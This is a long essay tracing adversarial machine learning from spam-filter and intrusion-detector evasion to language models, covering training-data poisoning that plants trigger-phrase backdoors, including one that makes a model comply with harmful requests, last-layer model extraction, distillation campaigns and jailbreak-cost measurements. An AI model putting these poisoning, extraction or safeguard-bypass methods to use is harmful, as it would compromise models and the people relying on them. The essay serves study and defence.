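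Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, extended the record to 2013, with 5.5 million messages. Despite the attention image spam received in 2006, fewer than 5% of messages in any year had an image attached. Spam increasingly contained links to legitimate sites such as Facebook and Google, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as an attempt to avoid detection. If they were right, spammers had developed a version of the good word attack that used links instead of words.

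The two largest collections, used by Calais Guerra and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, come from addresses set up to attract spam, so they show what spammers sent but not what reached anyone's inbox. Irwin and Friedman's messages came from a personal mail server and from about 3,000 school users. Some had already passed another server's checks, but those checks covered blacklists and mail protocol, not wording. SpamAssassin's rules look for known tricks, so they would not match an ordinary word like "meeting". We therefore can't tell from these collections how common good word attacks were.

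### Intrusion detectors that few organisations used

There was much less to observe for intrusion detectors. Sommer and Paxson pointed out in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite extensive research. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds.

An anomaly detector has to recognise things unlike anything in its training data, while a spam filter looks for more of what it has already seen. Normal network traffic is also very diverse, so unusual activity is often harmless. If a detector examines a million connections a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, someone has to investigate 1,000 false alarms. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" because the detector reports that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an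 attack. Good test data were hard to get, and attackers might try to evade the detector.

If few organisations run such a detector, intruders have little reason to learn how to imitate normal behaviour. The lack of known mimicry attacks therefore does not show that they are difficult, but it does mean that Wagner and Soto's study measured a weakness in a design rather than a common danger at the time. An operator who makes a detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms also makes it easier to evade, so a tester should use a setting whose false alarms an operator could tolerate.

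A Stanford lecture based partly on Sommer and Paxson's paper advises designers to narrow a detector's task and to find out what it can and cannot detect, and why. Attack studies can help with the second. The 2002 studies did this by searching for sequences of system calls that would never raise an alarm.

### What practitioners reported

As machine learning spread to other products, researchers began asking companies directly about attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and worried mainly about targeted phishing emails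 and malware.

When asked which attack would harm them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model theft. Only two chose adversarial examples, a form of evasion that alters inputs to fool a trained model. Kumar and colleagues suspected that the fear of poisoning came from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. The interviews recorded what people feared, which a famous incident can easily influence, rather than how often attacks occurred. The sample also left out startups and consisted mostly of organisations in security-sensitive fields.

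Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, contrasted this lack of preparation with the more than 2,300 papers researchers had written on the subject in six years. He also co-wrote the best-known criticism of those papers, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). A gradient shows how a model's output responds to a small change in each part of the input, and many attacks in research papers use it to choose the most effective change. Biggio and colleagues' poisoning attack used the same idea. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated attacks. They supported this with three case studies from industry, and their material included 100 evasive phishing pages.

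The criticism applies less to the early spam studies. In a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights, and Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer found good words without seeing the weights. But it chose words systematically and sent thousands of queries, and there is little evidence that real spammers went to that much trouble.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues broadened the criticism by comparing the threat models of the six most studied attacks with how organisations use AI. They noted that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. Karlberger and colleagues had encountered the same problem with SpamAssassin's lists of links.

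More recent work largely repeats the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders cannot see the model or send it queries, and because the features constrain one another. It also states, relying on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, that there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports new interviews modelled on those of 2020, and cites another study, with 72 participants, that also found low awareness of such threats.

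### Testing for attacks that nobody has seen

Attacks may be more common than the lack of known cases suggests, because a successful evasion looks like an ordinary input. In their interviews, Kumar and colleagues found little concern about attacks on machine learning systems, but they also found that most security engineers could not detect them, which suggests that many organisations would not notice an attack.

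Attackers may also change their methods. Wittel and Wu expected spammers to adopt stronger attacks only if the gain seemed greater than the effort, which is more likely when a filter becomes widespread or blocks the simpler tricks. Graham-Cumming had judged the known attacks impractical or defeatable, but he still wanted researchers to find new ones, and defences against them, before spammers did.

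A worst-case test also covers weaker attackers who are limited to the same changes, because none of them can do better than the best attack. Attackers who do not use gradients could try random changes and keep the best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that its gradient attack is similar to this, apart from how it chooses which changes to try. However, a random search may need far more attempts. Carlini (2021) noted in a talk that attackers of malware detectors have almost no opportunity to query them.

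The benefit is smaller when the system fails the test, because the tester learns that a strong attacker could succeed but not whether one is likely to try. Kumar and colleagues described risk as depending on both the damage an attack would cause and how likely it is. A simulated attack with full knowledge of the filter mainly measures the damage. An organisation that spent its whole budget on preventing such an attack could neglect the phishing emails and malware it faces every day.

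## How the early ideas reached neural network research

The gradient attacks that practitioners now call unrealistic go back to two papers from 2013. Security researchers who had worked on spam and malware wrote one, and neural network researchers studying how their systems represent images wrote the other.

### A field with a name

By 2013 the security researchers had regular meetings. After a workshop at NIPS in 2007, the journal *Machine Learning* published a special issue in 2010, and AISec, an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security, held its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio and Roli list these events in their history of the field, *Wild Patterns* (2017), as evidence that the field was well established before most neural network researchers noticed it.

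Researchers took several years to settle on a name for the field. Dalvi and colleagues used the term "adversarial classification" in 2004, and Lowd and Meek used "adversarial learning" in 2005. Huang and colleagues titled their 2011 AISec paper "Adversarial machine learning", and four of the Berkeley researchers published a textbook with the same title in 2018.

### Attacking a curved boundary

In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published a learned detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. When the detector used a nonlinear SVM, which has a curved boundary, their most aggressive attack worked for only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected the detector. Biggio and Roli recall reading this and wondering what would happen if someone designed an attack specifically for nonlinear classifiers, since Šrndić and Laskov's attack suited only linear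 ones.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built such an attack. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors, as was Blaine Nelson, the first author of the SpamBayes study. Their classifier gives each input x a score g(x) and treats it as malicious if the score is zero or more. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves this problem:

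minimise g(x)

subject to: d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures how much the attacker has changed the input, and d_max is the most the attacker can change it. The spammer of 2004 looked for the smallest change that worked, but this attacker makes as much change as d_max allows to get the lowest possible score, because a slight shift in the defender's threshold would stop an input that barely passes.

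The attacker lowers the classifier's score by following its gradient. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the attacker changes the most influential feature as far as possible and then moves on to the next. If the classifier is nonlinear, the gradient varies from point to point, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

The researchers tested this on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, with counts of about 100 keywords as features. Removing a keyword can break a file, so the attacker could only add keywords. The detector's threshold allowed it to block 0.5% of harmless files. Five to ten added keywords were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear SVM, while the nonlinear SVM took somewhat more. An attacker without access to the detector's internals could train a substitute on 100 files labeled by the detector and attack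 that instead, which worked almost as often.

The attack often stopped almost immediately against neural networks, because their scores hardly change far from the boundary and the gradient there was close to zero. The networks therefore seemed much more robust at first. The researchers then added a term to the attacker's objective that favours inputs resembling known legitimate files. They called it the mimicry component, after the mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors. It gave the attack a direction to follow, and many more files got past the networks. A tester who had tried only the first version would have wrongly concluded that the networks were secure.

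The paper drew on earlier research into attacks on learning systems and defences against them. This research accounts for 18 of its 26 references, including work by Dalvi and colleagues, Lowd and Meek, and the Berkeley group.

### Images that look unchanged

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started by asking whether individual units in a network stand for recognisable features, such as a curved stroke in a digit. They found that random combinations of units were just as easy to interpret as single units. They then tested a common assumption, that a network which recognises an image will also recognise it after a tiny change. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

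minimise ‖r‖

subject to: f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the network's decision and ‖r‖ is the straight-line size of the change. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues used an approximate method. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see large changes to the background or to the shape of the objects, but the changes were almost invisible. AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches, although the average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range. Szegedy and colleagues called such images "adversarial examples".

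Random noise did far less harm than deliberate changes. A network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but it misclassified every digit after deliberate changes about one sixteenth as strong.

An invented example shows how tiny changes to an image can add up in a linear classifier. The image has 100,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every pixel by 1% of the brightness range, always in the direction that helps the attack, the score moves by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. Spam filters also had many features, but spammers can't make such small changes to them because they have to add or remove whole words.

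Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether changes designed for one network would fool another. They split 60,000 images of digits in half, then trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. The table shows how often each network misclassified test images altered to fool the first network.

| Change to the images | First network | Different size, same training half | Same size, other training half |
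|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change found that fools the first network | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about the same strength | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same change, enlarged by more than half | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of about that strength | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The changes transferred, but at their original strength they had little effect on the network trained on different data. Most of the evidence for transfer between training sets comes from the enlarged changes.

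The researchers also mixed adversarial examples into the training data, much as Lowd and Meek had retrained their filters on disguised spam. They wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and a small network's error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for a carefully tuned standard method.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. The limits for its eight main layers multiply to about 790,000. A small enough limit would rule out adversarial examples, so they suggested penalising large limits during training, although a large limit does not prove that such examples exist.

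The paper has 13 references. None of them is to the research on spam filters, intrusion detectors or poisoning.

### Rediscovered, new and lost

Biggio and Roli argue that adversarial machine learning began in 2004, and that many later papers wrongly implied it began in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their work at a conference. They say research on deep networks had independently rediscovered things that security researchers already knew. The claim needs checking, because they were defending their own work, among others, as having come first.

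The comparison with earlier work holds up well for some methods. Distillation, a defence for neural networks, failed against attackers who trained a substitute classifier, as in the PDF study. Later attacks also took repeated gradient steps and moved back within the budget after each one, as the PDF study had done. The link between adversarial training, in which a neural network is retrained on simulated attacks, and the 2004 filter by Dalvi and colleagues is looser. That filter used the spammer's rule to work out the possible original messages, although Biggio and Roli describe it as repeatedly retrained on simulated attacks. Lowd and Meek's retraining is closer to adversarial training.

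Biggio and Roli criticise others for overlooking earlier work, but their own starting date of 2004 also leaves out earlier studies. Kearns and Li analysed malicious training data in 1993, and Wagner and Soto computed attacks on intrusion detectors in 2002. *Wild Patterns* cites neither study, although its 125 references include a 2002 paper on fooling fingerprint readers with fake fingers.

Two papers published in the same year independently used gradients for evasion, so it is understandable that Szegedy and colleagues did not cite the other one. Their changes to images were new because they were too small to see. The transfer of attacks between models was only partly new, since the PDF study had already used a substitute model, and Graham-Cumming had trained a second filter on the first filter's outputs in 2004. Szegedy and colleagues showed that transfer also happens between networks of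 different sizes and, more weakly, between networks with no training images in common.

Neural network research did not keep the early work's account of the attacker's costs. In Lowd and Meek's work, the cost of a disguise represented what the spammer lost by changing the advertisement. The image study used the size of the change only to measure how close two images were, which made sense for studying stability. Later security papers kept this measure, though an attacker may not care how large a change is. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples should be minimally changed. They recommend performance curves like those of 2014 instead.

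The two lines of research had some contact. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 image study, commented on the timeline in *Wild Patterns*. David Wagner, who had co-written the 2002 mimicry study, worked with Nicholas Carlini on a 2017 paper that got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Some later papers also cite both lines. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) cites the Berkeley papers of 2006 and 2010 along with the PDF study. *When AI reviews science* (2026), on AI in peer review, cites the 2006 paper alongside well-known neural network research.

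### The dispute over small changes

Goodfellow also co-wrote the best-known criticism of research on small changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it by no more than a small mathematical distance, and wins if the network misclassifies the result. The researchers looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make undetectable changes, but could not find a compelling one.

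The usual example of an attack was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could just knock the sign over, and that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally does need to fool a copyright detector, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping. Spammers write their own messages and need only get the advertisement across. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempted some earlier security research from their criticism, including work on spam, because it had described its attackers realistically.

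They also described an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the system gets one wrong. If a network misclassifies 2% of these images, this takes 50 attempts on average. A defence that raises the error rate to 5% reduces that to 20, even if it makes the network more resistant to small changes. Many of the defences they reviewed did increase errors on ordinary images.

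To show how narrow the protection could be, they attacked the best available defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, so the digits stayed readable, and the defended network got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six queries to find an error.

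Goodfellow disagreed with part of the argument, and the paper includes his reply. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against several models. A gradient attack may target a tiny share of all possible images and still succeed nearly every time. He also considered small changes a useful subject for basic research that might later help security.

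He wanted researchers to weigh ordinary accuracy against resistance to attack by estimating how often attackers would actually be present. In one comparison, a defended network was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the assumed method. This answers the objection about ordinary errors if someone can estimate that share, but it doesn't make the assumed attacker realistic. The critics noted that Goodfellow and his co-authors had intended small changes as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other attacks. By 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

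### What NIST kept from 2006

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to give both communities a common vocabulary. Its March 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. For predictive systems, which include classifiers, the taxonomy keeps most of the Berkeley categories in some form.

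| Berkeley category | NIST taxonomy, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Causative attack | Training-time attack, or poisoning |
| Exploratory attack | Deployment-time attack, which includes evasion and most privacy attacks |
| Integrity | Kept |
| Availability | Kept, but defined as timely and reliable access to the system |
| Privacy, added in 2011 | Kept, and extended to secrets about the model itself |
| Targeted or indiscriminate | No longer a separate axis, though "targeted poisoning" remains |

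The new definition of availability is closer to the one used in ordinary computer security, but the category still includes poisoning that makes a classifier's answers useless, so the old ambiguity remains. The category also has a better example of an exploratory availability attack, the energy-latency attack, in which someone sends a model inputs that use up its time or power. The Berkeley group suggested an early version of this, slowing down a mail filter with images.

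NIST describes the attacker's capabilities in more detail. They now include control of the model's parameters or source code, which matters when organisations download models that others have trained. NIST also distinguishes attackers who can choose the labels of their training examples from those who can't. Poisoning without control of the labels is now called "clean-label" poisoning, a term that fits the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger an error. The Berkeley game of 2010 allowed an attacker to act during both training and use, but the table of eight attacks had no separate entry for attacks that did so.

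The classification covers the type of system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but not the attacker's costs. A tester who wants to know whether an attack is worth carrying out still needs something like Lowd and Meek's cost function.

The 2025 edition adds an index with a code for each type of attack. In a presentation on the new edition, Vassilev said the index would make precise references easier and help companies build tools for checking compliance. On the report's web page, NIST lists an error on the first page of the index, which a future revision may correct.

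For generative models, which produce text or images, the index adds a fourth goal called misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on the model's use. The list for these models has no entry for evasion, but it includes prompt injection, in which text in a language model's input acts as an instruction against the wishes of the user or operator. Prompt injection appears under all four goals, so a tester cannot infer the attacker's goal from the technique alone.

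## Applying the early tests to language models

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. It writes open-ended answers, while a spam filter only assigns a label. Researchers can still measure, as earlier researchers did for filters, how much corrupted training data and how many queries an attacker needs, and how much effort it takes to get past the defences.

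### How many poisoned documents it takes

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker can add to the training data much as a spammer could add to a filter's. Larger models usually train on more text, so if the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, as earlier studies of pretraining had assumed, poisoning becomes harder as models grow.

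Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio earlier research had recommended for a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

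The poison planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, the trigger and a string of random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by over 200 at the end of training for every size of model. The attack also worked every time with 500 documents, but it failed with 100.

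The table compares those 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens, with the number an attacker would need in order to control 0.1% of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues assumed that share in a 2024 study.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
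| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

For the largest model, the old assumption overstated the attacker's work by a factor of about 600.

The pattern also held for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more samples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples a model learns from in one step. The researchers suspect that the model has to be trained on poisoned samples in a certain number of separate steps.

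The result was the same for fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage that trains the model on example requests and answers. Here the backdoor made the model Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The attacker needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

### Why the early work counted shares

Kearns and Li's 1993 theorem and the 2008 SpamBayes study both expressed the attacker's power as a share of the training data. In the 2006 bound for the sphere-shaped detector, the number of attack points grew in proportion to the number of clean points. A reader of the early work would therefore have expected the number of attack points needed to grow in proportion to the training data, contrary to the result for language models.

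The 1993 theorem is still correct, but it concerns the average error over ordinary inputs. Applied loosely to the largest model, with 0.00016% of the data corrupted, it implies that no learner can guarantee an average error below about 0.00016%. A trigger phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text adds almost nothing to this average, even if the model fails every time the phrase appears. A model can therefore be nearly perfect by the 1993 measure and still fail whenever an attacker supplies the trigger.

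SpamBayes shows why the amount of clean data may not matter. The dictionary attack was meant to make common words look like spam, so it had to outweigh all the legitimate emails that contained them, and a larger training set has more of those. But if the attacker plants spam with a meaningless word such as "HLAHEJGE", which occurs in no ordinary email, the filter's formula gives that word a score of 1, the highest possible, whether the filter has trained on ten thousand emails or ten million. The filter then adjusts the scores of rare words, but the adjustment depends on how many emails contain the word, not on the size of the collection. The 2008 researchers had no reason to try this, because they wanted the filter to block ordinary mail.

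Something similar probably happens in a language model. Clean text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model learns from the examples that do. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any weakening that does occur.

If this explanation is right, the share of poisoned data should still matter for attacks on a model's ordinary behaviour, and two studies from 2026 measured such attacks by share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) kept the clean documents intact and inserted gibberish or French translations until the poison made up a chosen share of the tokens. It then measured how well models of four sizes predicted clean text. The damage from a given share depended on the model's size and on how far training had progressed.

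*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined poison planted in public discussions to make a model favour one of two named entities. A clean model with 65 million parameters favoured the intended entity 55.3% of the time. This figure rose by 3.0 percentage points when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%, so a hundredfold increase in poison increased the effect about sixfold. The effect of a given share was roughly the same for larger models, particularly at the higher shares. Because the study fixed the share of poison rather than the absolute amount, it neither confirms nor contradicts the result for backdoors.

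### What later training removes

The propaganda study also tested how much of the poison's effect survives when a developer turns a pretrained model into an assistant, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. After fine-tuning on instructions, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect. The models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters had been no harder to poison at first, but they kept less than 15%.

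It is doubtful how far this applies to backdoors. A preference between two entities can show up in many ordinary conversations, but a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, so later training has fewer chances to correct it. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on persistence as inconclusive. They cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, though Hubinger's team had not planted them during pretraining. When Souly's team ran their own language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had too few cases to explain why the rates differed.

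The October 2025 study has other limits. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and its backdoors were simple and easy to measure. A backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions only in certain circumstances might need more examples, but the researchers did not test this, or whether a developer could filter out the poisoned documents beforehand. Getting text into a training collection does seem feasible. The study cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a widely used training collection.

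The result changes the unit testers use to measure poisoning more than it changes their method. If a developer reports that a model withstood a poisoned share of 0.001%, readers learn little about its resistance to backdoors unless the developer also gives the number of poisoned documents.

### What extraction recovers

Lowd and Meek's spammer needed to find only one message that the filter would accept and that was close enough to the spam he wanted to send. People who query language models sometimes attempt model extraction, which means trying to recover the model's parameters or reproduce its behaviour. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish two versions of this goal. A copy has high fidelity if it gives nearly the same output as the original for every input, and high accuracy if it performs as well as the original on some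 kind of task.

They aimed for fidelity, but only for the last layer of the model. A language model converts the text p it has received so far into a list of h numbers, written g(p), where h is called the hidden dimension or width. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · g(p)

The model then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, h. For example, the largest LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192.

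An outsider can use this difference in size to find the width. Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, with the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the two hidden numbers are a and b, the scores are a, b and a + b. The outsider might see the scores 2, 1, 3 for one text, 0, 4, 4 for another and 5, −1, 4 for a third. The last score is always the sum of the other two, so the three scores must come from only two hidden numbers.

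Once an outsider has collected h independent sets of scores from a real model, where h is the model's width, every further set is a combination of those. Slightly more than 2,048 sets were enough to identify the width of a Pythia model as 2,048. Carlini and colleagues came within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, a small version of GPT-2, they got 757 instead of the official 768, because the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

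The same calculation also recovers W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Lowd and Meek's attacker faced a similar limit and could learn only the ratios between a filter's weights.

Commercial services did not show users the complete scores, but some gave enough related information for the researchers to reconstruct them. For less than $20, they extracted the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. They had OpenAI's approval and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, so these prices no longer apply.

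The last layer is a small part of a model, with about 262 million of the 65 billion weights (0.4%) in the largest LLaMA model. Knowing it also doesn't reveal which requests the model would wrongly answer, although Carlini and colleagues thought it might help with later attacks.

The early theory predicted this division fairly well. Linear classifiers with continuous features had proved easy to reconstruct, and the last layer of a language model is linear. The rest of the model is highly nonlinear, and classifiers with curved boundaries had looked much harder to reconstruct. According to Carlini and colleagues, none of the existing methods for extracting whole networks worked on production language models.

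### Copying through millions of queries

In 2026, developers complained mainly about copying for accuracy. This is done by distillation, which here means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, but many forbid competitors to distil those models.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. The queries focused on valuable skills such as coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still querying Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to that model within 24 hours.

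Other developers made similar accusations in the same month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese companies had moved from simply collecting a model's written reasoning to combining generated text with large-scale data cleaning and further training. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported another accusation, against operators linked to Alibaba.

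All these figures come from companies that compete with those they accuse. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners, and outsiders can't easily check this evidence. It used the attributions to argue for restrictions on computer chip exports to China. Computer Weekly points out that US developers also face accusations of training on other people's data without permission. Even if the counts of exchanges are all correct, they don't show how much the competitors' models improved as a result.

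These counts are not directly comparable with the early ones, because a language model's answer can contain far more information than a spam filter's. Lowd and Meek's algorithm needed a median of 261,000 queries to disguise one spam message against naive Bayes with a full dictionary, more than Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek's whole campaign. But each query returned only "blocked" or "accepted", so all 261,000 answers would fit into about 33 kilobytes. If Claude's answers averaged 300 words, 150,000 of them would contain 45 million words. A query limit that would seriously hinder an attacker who gets one bit per query may therefore hardly hinder one who gets hundreds of words.

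The goals also differ in when the attacker can stop. A spammer can stop after finding a good enough disguise, and someone extracting the last layer can stop soon after collecting h sets of scores. Copying a model has no such end point, because more answers may always improve the copy, and the copier has a reason to start again with each new model.

The defender's problem looks more familiar. Nelson and colleagues noted that real attackers would need to hide their queries. The accounts in Anthropic's report sent fewer than 700 messages each on average, and a single request to analyse some data looks harmless. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns such as thousands of variations on one request from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also says it is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training competing models without making them worse for customers.

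Early researchers contributed to the study of this kind of copying mainly by asking how many queries an attacker needs. Some also anticipated the method, notably Graham-Cumming with his second filter in 2004 and Vorobeychik and Li with their 2014 proof about imitating classifiers. Neither result shows how many queries it would take to copy a system that writes essays and computer programs. The early researchers also studied imitation mainly as a step towards evasion, whereas the copy itself would be the product for the companies in Anthropic's report.

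### Expert time as a measure

The closest counterpart to getting spam past a filter is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer wants it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests to the same model. Official testers measure a model's resistance by how long an expert takes to find one.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. The report appeared in December 2025 and drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). By the time it was published,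 the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The number of words a spammer added measured how much the disguise spoiled the advertisement, and the number of queries measured how much information the spammer had to collect. Expert hours measure the work of finding an attack, but do not by themselves measure the quality of the result. The UK AI Security Institute deals with quality separately, by requiring the jailbroken model to be almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards. In Lowd and Meek's terms, it counts only attacks with a low cost.

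A universal jailbreak can also be reused, just as a spammer can use one list of good words for a whole campaign. If an attacker spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and uses it for 1,000 requests, the search time averages about 25 seconds per request. If the developer blocks it after ten requests, the average is 42 minutes. Expert time is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how long the jailbreak will keep working, just as Lowd and Meek's query counts were hard to interpret without the number of accounts behind the filter.

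The time also varies with the subject of the request, so a single figure for a whole model would hide large differences. A summary of Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who works at the institute, also says that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

More capable models did not have noticeably better safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. The early work loosely predicted this, since the more accurate of Lowd and Meek's two filters was easier to evade with queries.

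### The same search on four models

Expert time is hard to reproduce because it depends on the expert. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI instead compares four leading models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, all based on publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. The figures are from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

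| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

With half as many attempts, expert guidance produced about six times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on Grok 4.5, and about thirteen times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Spam researchers had found a similar difference between random words and well-chosen ones.

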